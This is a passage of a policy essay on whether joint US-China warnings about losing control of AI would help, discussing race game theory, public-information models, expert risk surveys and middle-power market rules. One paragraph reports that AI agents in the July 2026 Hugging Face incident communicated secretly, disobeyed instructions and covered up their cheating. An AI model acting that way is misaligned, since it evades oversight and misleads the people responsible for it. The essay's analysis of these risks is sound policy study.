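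Within days, Chinese state media narrowed what the Shenzhen declaration might mean for nuclear weapons. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) argued that three-way negotiations were neither fair nor realistic at this stage, because China's arsenal is so much smaller than the other two. This doesn't contradict the declaration, since China had promised a dialogue, not negotiations. Still, American officials could expect Chinese state media to narrow a joint sentence about AI in a similar way.

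China can point to American conduct in return. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips. Chinese ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times. Bessent sees no conflict because he thinks keeping humans involved in military decisions has "nothing to do with competition". Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seems to want both countries to manage the risks together while it keeps its lead. If Chinese leaders agree with Cui, they may treat AI safety as something to trade for access to chips. A trade dispute could then lead them to stop cooperating even if they were as worried about AI as before.

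### The meeting expected in Miami

Trump and Xi may meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit near Miami. TASR's *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami* (2026) gives the dates as 14 and 15 December, and as of 4 December the summit had not taken place. If both governments then publish a sentence about humans and military decisions, other countries could treat Bessent's claim as confirmed, but a sentence from Washington alone would add little to what they learned from his interview.

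The two presidents could also begin with the sentence from Lima, which Xi has already accepted. Trump would only have to agree that a human should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, which would not slow any American AI company. But they would still have said nothing about whether people could lose control of AI outside the armed forces.

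## When do such statements fail or do harm?

Trump and Xi could publish a joint warning about losing control of AI without getting closer to preventing it. They might mean different things by it. Each might conclude from the other's alarm that his own country has to build advanced AI first. The warning might rest on a bad estimate of the danger, or reassure voters who would otherwise have demanded a law. And if either president publicly refused to sign, other governments would learn that the two disagree. Careful drafting can solve only some of these problems.

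### Agreement on words alone

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, warns that consensus negotiations at the UN risk weakening texts to the minimum that every government will accept. Governments also often agree on a sentence because each can interpret it as it likes. Such ambiguity can do more damage than weak wording, which at least shows how little the signatories agree on. Each government may think the others have accepted its own interpretation, and later accuse them of cheating.

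In 1967, for example, the UN Security Council called for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The French text has *des territoires*, which can mean "from the territories". Israel and its neighbours have argued ever since over whether the resolution covers all of that land or only part.

The large number of texts on AI adds to the confusion, since a government can cite whichever one supports what it already does. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes AI governance as fragmented, with overlapping institutions and competing agendas. It contrasts this with the broad cooperation that led to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* similarly calls joint efforts on AI so far "mostly disjointed and reactive".

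An ambiguous text is useful only if governments later make it precise. Diplomats defend ambiguity because it lets rivals start cooperating before they agree on everything. The climate convention might never have existed if governments had first had to define "dangerous" warming, but world leaders then took seventeen years to accept a figure for it.

American and Chinese negotiators found a better solution in the Shanghai Communiqué of February 1972. Each side stated its own position on Vietnam and Korea in separate paragraphs, instead of hiding their differences behind shared wording, and the two then listed what they both accepted. The American paragraph on Taiwan was deliberately ambiguous, but the communiqué made clear that the two sides did not fully agree. A similar text on AI could record American opposition to global regulation and China's objection to chip controls, then state in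 one sentence the danger that both accept.

Negotiators could also test a draft on real cases, for example by asking each government whether the July break-in at Hugging Face was a loss of control. If their answers differ, they don't yet agree on what the phrase means, and it is much better to learn this while drafting than in a crisis.

### Warnings that speed up a race

A leader who says that superintelligence could kill everyone also implies that it would be extraordinarily powerful, and some listeners will care more about the power. In the worked example from the discussion of game theory, a state with D = 2 holds back if it is sure its rival will, because joint restraint brings 3 and racing alone only 4 − 2 = 2. Suppose a foreign president's speech convinces this state's government that superintelligence is twice as dangerous as it thought, which raises D to 4, and that whoever builds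 it first will dominate the world, which raises the prize for racing alone from 4 to 9. Racing alone now brings 9 − 4 = 5, more than the 3 from joint restraint, so the government would race even if it were sure its rival would hold back, despite being more afraid of superintelligence than before.

People have already used the danger of AI as an argument for racing. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recommended that the United States compete fiercely to stay ahead, partly because a healthy lead would give it time to make superintelligence safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that he seemed to assume both that China would not start a preventive war and that the United States would use its lead to work on safety. It also quotes a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of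 losing control if they thought the alternative was falling behind a rival.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, were among the first to treat talk of a race as a danger separate from an actual race. They feared that it would encourage developers to neglect safety and make conflict more likely. Later research has mostly examined how this talk affects regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American officials and companies invoke competition with China to argue for light rules at home. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and not to burden developers with European-style regulation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) found that industry representatives at US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024 linked American values to the unfettered development of AI, and that some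 senators then took up the idea.

Talk of an AI race has also affected China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just after the White House published an AI plan whose first line declares a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

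China may not yet see AI as a race for supremacy. According to Transformer, China's main AI plan does not mention artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and its top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race for global dominance largely a fiction that Western actors promote, often to their own benefit. If he is right, the worst thing a warning could do is persuade Beijing that AI is a decisive weapon. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that when one country races, its opponents become more likely to race too. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the study behind the Transformer article, so these sources don't independently confirm one another.

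A country that believes it is losing a decisive race might even attack. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports on Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which players act as governments and AI companies. Players whose country had fallen behind often started a conflict to stop a rival from locking in its dominance, even after strong efforts to make AI safe. Real governments would presumably be more cautious, since players risk nothing by starting an imaginary war.

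However, most of this evidence concerns people who promised to win, not leaders who warned that AI could escape human control. Leaders already talk about winning, and if they don't mention the danger, the public will hear only about what there is to gain. A warning can also make winning seem less valuable. For example, a president could say that no country, including his own, knows how to control superintelligence, so the first to build it would gain nothing.

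A leader would be more convincing if their government also gave something up. *Demonstrating Restraint* argues that the United States should show restraint for its own benefit, not as a favour to its adversaries, because a preventive war with a comparable power would do it enormous harm. The paper notes that the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war.

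Comparing AI to nuclear weapons, as the Center for AI Safety did in its one-sentence statement, conveys how serious the danger is but may also suggest an arms race, so campaigners might also reconsider that comparison. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars tend to reject the "arms race" label for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology, though they accept that countries could race to build military AI. Pandemics, which the Center also mentioned, are a safer comparison because nobody expects to win one.

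### What a public refusal reveals

Asking leaders to sign a statement also gives them an opportunity to refuse in public. When the United States and Britain refused in Paris in 2025, other governments could still wonder why, but a plainer refusal leaves them little hope of cooperation. According to Transformer, after Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI in 2026, Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard".

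Whether asking governments to sign a warning is worth the risk depends on what they already expect of one another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a worried government is 80% likely to sign, and an unworried one is 20% likely to sign out of politeness. State A has D = 2, so it restrains itself only if it thinks its rival, B, is at least 50% likely to do the same. For simplicity, assume that B restrains itself if it is worried and races if it isn't.

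If A initially thinks B is 40% likely to be worried about AI risk, A races. Asking B to sign a statement can then only help. If B signs, A's estimate rises to 73% and A holds back. If B refuses, the estimate falls to 14% and A races, as it would have done anyway. But if A starts at 60%, it is already holding back. B has a 44% chance of refusing, which would lower A's estimate to 27% and start the race that campaigners wanted to prevent.

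Washington and Beijing seem closer to the first case, since each already suspects the other of trying to get ahead, and this favours asking. But a refusal could still do lasting harm that the example leaves out, because a leader who has refused may find it embarrassing to sign later, especially where people attack politicians for cooperating with a rival. After Sanders spoke alongside two Chinese scientists, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Still, even a blunt public refusal need not be final. Within about a week, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two countries were considering official AI talks led by Bessent.

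Diplomats usually avoid public refusals by asking governments privately before proposing a text. Campaigners could ask leaders to sign confidentially, and promise to publish the statement only once a set number of countries, or specific countries, had signed. No leader would then have to be the first to sign publicly, and any leader could refuse privately.

Many treaties contain a similar condition. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took effect only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that had produced 55% of that group's emissions in 1990. This took from 1997 to 2005. Organisers need to choose a condition they can meet. The 1996 nuclear test ban requires ratification by 44 named states, including the United States and China, and thirty years later it was still not in force.

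### When the shared estimate is wrong

Governments that want to act together will pay special attention to information they all have, even if it is mistaken. The economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin analysed this problem in "Social Value of Public Information" (2002). In their model, each person wants to choose an action that fits the facts and matches what others choose. A number r between 0 and 1 measures how much people care about matching. Everyone sees the same public estimate of the facts, and each person also has a private one.

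The public estimate has precision α and each private estimate has precision β, where precision is one divided by the variance. People who care only about the facts give the public estimate a weight of α/(α + β). If they also want to match one another, the weight rises to α/(α + β(1 − r)), where r, between 0 and 1, is how much they care about matching. If α = β and r = 0.5, the weight rises from one half to two thirds.

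People give the public estimate more weight because it also helps them predict what others will do. Suppose everyone starts by giving it a weight of 50%. Someone who wants to match the others knows the public estimate they are using but can only guess at their private ones, so that person's best weight is 62.5%. If everyone moves to 62.5%, the best weight becomes 65.6%, and the process continues until the weight settles at two thirds.

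Suppose a communiqué puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, while a government's own scientists say 2%. If the government trusts both equally, it believes the chance is 6%. But if it gives matching other governments' actions half the weight in its decision (r = 0.5), it acts as though the chance were 7.3%, because it expects them to use the communiqué too. An error in the communiqué affects all governments in the same direction, whereas if they rely on separate assessments, one country's exaggeration may cancel out another's complacency.

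Weak statements could make governments complacent. If twenty governments endorse a text that treats AI mainly as a source of growth, an official whose own experts are alarmed has a reason to act less alarmed than those experts are. The weak summit texts since 2024 may already have had this effect.

In Morris and Shin's model, a public estimate leaves people worse off than having none only if its precision, α, is less than β(2r − 1), where β is the precision of private estimates and r is the weight people put on matching each other. At r = 0.5 a public estimate never does harm, and at r = 0.75 it does harm only if private estimates are more than twice as precise. Lars Svensson argued in a 2006 comment that the model therefore mostly supports openness. Matching also brings no overall benefit in this model, because one person's gain from it is another's loss. George-Marios Angeletos and Alessandro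 Pavan showed in "Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information" (2007) that public information can be more valuable when people do gain by acting together, as states do in an assurance game.

Most governments probably know less about frontier AI than they could learn from a good international report, because the companies hold most of the evidence. The American government may be an exception, since it can question the companies directly. A joint statement is therefore more likely to improve decisions in Norway or Kenya than in the United States. To limit the damage from a mistaken statement, leaders could cite the evidence they relied on, set a date for reviewing it, and keep funding assessments by their own scientists. They could also avoid giving a single figure for the probability of catastrophe.

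### What experts disagree about

Such a figure would be hard to defend anyway. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 3% among the specialists and 0.38% among the superforecasters, and months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer. A government that has D = 2 using the specialists' figure would have D = 0.25 using the superforecasters' figure, and would then race regardless of what its rival did.

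Katja Grace and colleagues conducted a larger survey in 2023, which 2,778 AI researchers answered. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of them saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. However, most of the researchers they contacted did not reply, and AI researchers are not necessarily experts in forecasting the consequences of AI.

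Some sceptics doubt that AI will advance as quickly as others fear, because even brilliant inventions must go through procurement and production before they change the world. James Fearon, the political scientist who developed the theory of audience costs, asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people, by hypothesis, cannot conceive of. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* replies that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, and gives the example of viruses, which were hard to imagine before modern medicine. It also argues that the stakes are high enough for governments to take the danger seriously even if they think the fears are probably unfounded. A sceptic could answer that the same argument would justify expensive precautions against almost any imaginable disaster.

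Others accept that AI is dangerous but reject talk of extinction. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two writers who claim no special knowledge of AI see little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face incident acted of their own volition. But they note that the agents communicated secretly, disobeyed instructions and covered up their cheating, and that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. They expect the necessary measures to be less sweeping than campaigners claim. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that governments are turning attention and resources to hypothetical systems while AI is already harming people through surveillance and automated weapons.

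The International AI Safety Report is the best available starting point for governments that disagree about AI risk. Governments commissioned it after the Bletchley summit. More than 100 experts wrote the second edition, published in February 2026, under Yoshua Bengio's oversight, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. The first edition sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. In the second, the experts concluded that existing systems lacked the capabilities needed for a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. They also acknowledged that experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is.

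The report could therefore supply definitions and a summary of the evidence, but not an agreed probability. Leaders could sign a sentence such as "Scientists disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI, and we will prepare for the possibility." A government could accept this without believing extinction is likely, and new evidence would be less likely to embarrass the government later. But signing the sentence would show little about how much it was willing to sacrifice.

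The report also has weaknesses as a baseline. The experts finished it before the break-ins of July 2026, so their conclusion about existing systems may already be out of date. Bengio has signed several campaign statements about AI, so sceptics have reason to question his neutrality, though he did not write the report alone. TIME reported that the United States had declined to back the second edition, so the Chinese government can't assume the US government accepts even the parts on which the experts agree.

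### Statements in place of action

Leaders can use a statement to look active while avoiding a law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of the largest American AI companies signed an accord that Trump called "morally binding". *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) objects that the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. Critics of the Paris Call also criticized its lack of enforcement. But Trump had already opposed strict regulation, so the accord probably didn't replace a law he would otherwise have supported.

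Experiments show that voluntary measures can weaken support for stronger ones. In "Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?" (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz found that hearing about companies' voluntary environmental programmes, even modest ones, made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict regulation, especially if every company in the industry took part. In "Nudging out support for a carbon tax" (2019), David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein found that people supported a carbon tax less when they could choose a painless policy instead, but the effect shrank when they were told how little that policy would achieve. A leader who warns about AI could likewise say that the warning is not enough and name the bill or negotiation that will follow.

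Wilkinson and colleagues argue more broadly that governments have failed to coordinate because of their incentives, not for lack of foresight, and that better summits or clearer principles cannot change those incentives. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it has no reason to accept international limits. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential models. Middle powers worry more about losing access to AI than about making it safe. Regulators also have far less money than the companies. When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it promised £100 million over two years, which is less than a major AI company spends in a week.

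The Chatham House paper therefore expects rapid progress only after a crisis, such as a financial collapse or a loss of control over an AI system. It cites the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986. By September, governments had agreed to rules they had long resisted, adopting conventions on reporting nuclear accidents and helping one another after them. The financial crisis of 2007–08 also led to stricter rules for banks. The paper recommends that governments prepare for a crisis now by drafting treaties with agreed red lines and giving public AI institutes formal powers to respond in an emergency.

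Their examples are limited because people survived Chernobyl and could learn from it, whereas no government would be left to negotiate if the first major loss of control killed everyone. Their theory also had an early test in the months after the paper. The break-ins of July 2026 led to two statements by groups of leaders and to talks between Washington and Beijing, but to no binding international rules. Perhaps the incidents did too little damage to count as a crisis.

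Statements can still be useful under the Chatham House argument, which holds that international agreements "cannot proceed without shared basic assessments of risk" and that governments respond to a disaster together only if they see it as a collective threat. If leaders had already said that losing control of AI would endanger every country, they would find it harder to dismiss a serious accident as one company's mistake. A statement made now could therefore matter mainly in the week after a disaster.

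*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) is more optimistic. It claims that major powers are beginning to agree on four grave risks: attacks on computer systems, help with biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and autonomous systems that their operators can't reliably control. It describes the last as the most debated. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished the article from Forbes in July 2026, with a disclaimer that the views were not necessarily its own.

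The article also finds agreement on practical measures. South Korean rules and a Chinese framework single out models trained with roughly 10²⁶ computing operations, and an American draft law would set a comparable threshold. In June, Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary scheme that would let the government examine some frontier models for up to 30 days before release. New York's law gives developers about 72 hours to report serious incidents. A joint statement that included such a threshold and deadline would avoid much of the usual vagueness, but leaders would have to revise the threshold as developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power.

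Much of this evidence comes from companies, research laboratories, American states and bills that have not passed. A rule in New York shows little about what President Trump would promise President Xi. Agreement also seems strongest on misuse. The article's best example of US-Chinese cooperation is Bessent's announcement in May of a protocol to keep advanced models away from terrorists, which concerns misuse rather than AI escaping control.

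Both accounts can be true, because governments may agree on a list of dangers and still see more benefit in racing. In the worked example, two governments could both fear all four risks and still have D below 1. The Chatham House paper explains more convincingly why the United States and China have done so little, but it gives less detail on how middle powers could change their incentives before a crisis.

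### Using market access

Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr proposed one way to do this in a commentary for Project Syndicate. According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members to allow AI companies into their combined markets only if the companies meet common safety requirements, including mandatory testing before release and independent audits. The countries would also share testing facilities and report incidents to one another. LaForge and Orr suggest that the countries agree on an agenda, including red lines, before the next AI summit, in Geneva in June 2027.

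Anton Leicht doubts that middle powers have this much influence. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he calls the pursuit of leverage unrealistic and recommends that safety advocates in these countries work on how people use AI there instead. But he observes that companies could hardly develop wholly separate products for such markets, so a rule about what they may sell could also affect what they build.

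Washington might retaliate, and it has already shown that it can cut off access to AI models. According to Brookings, Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time when Washington ordered it in June to block foreigners, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. A country whose hospitals and banks depended on such a model would think carefully before threatening to exclude it.

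Even without American retaliation, no country would want to impose the rules alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that independent audits would cost a company 10 and that each middle power's market is worth 3 to it. If one country demands audits, the company leaves, and that country loses access to the company's models. If four countries demand them, the company would lose 12 by leaving, so it accepts. Each government therefore wants to join if it expects at least three others to. This is an assurance game, and unlike the game between Washington and Beijing, it doesn't need either superpower to take part.

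A public statement could help governments reach the number of countries needed for the rules to begin, but only if their leaders named the tests, the start date and that number. No government could learn from a general warning about extinction whether its neighbours were prepared to lose access to the best models.

The warning could still be useful in a trade dispute. World Trade Organization rules on services allow measures necessary to protect human life, but a country that uses this exception must show that it isn't simply protecting its own companies. Its case would be stronger if its leader had explained the danger publicly before it restricted the market, and if it applied the same tests to domestic developers. The rules would not cover a company that built a dangerous model and used it only in its own laboratories.
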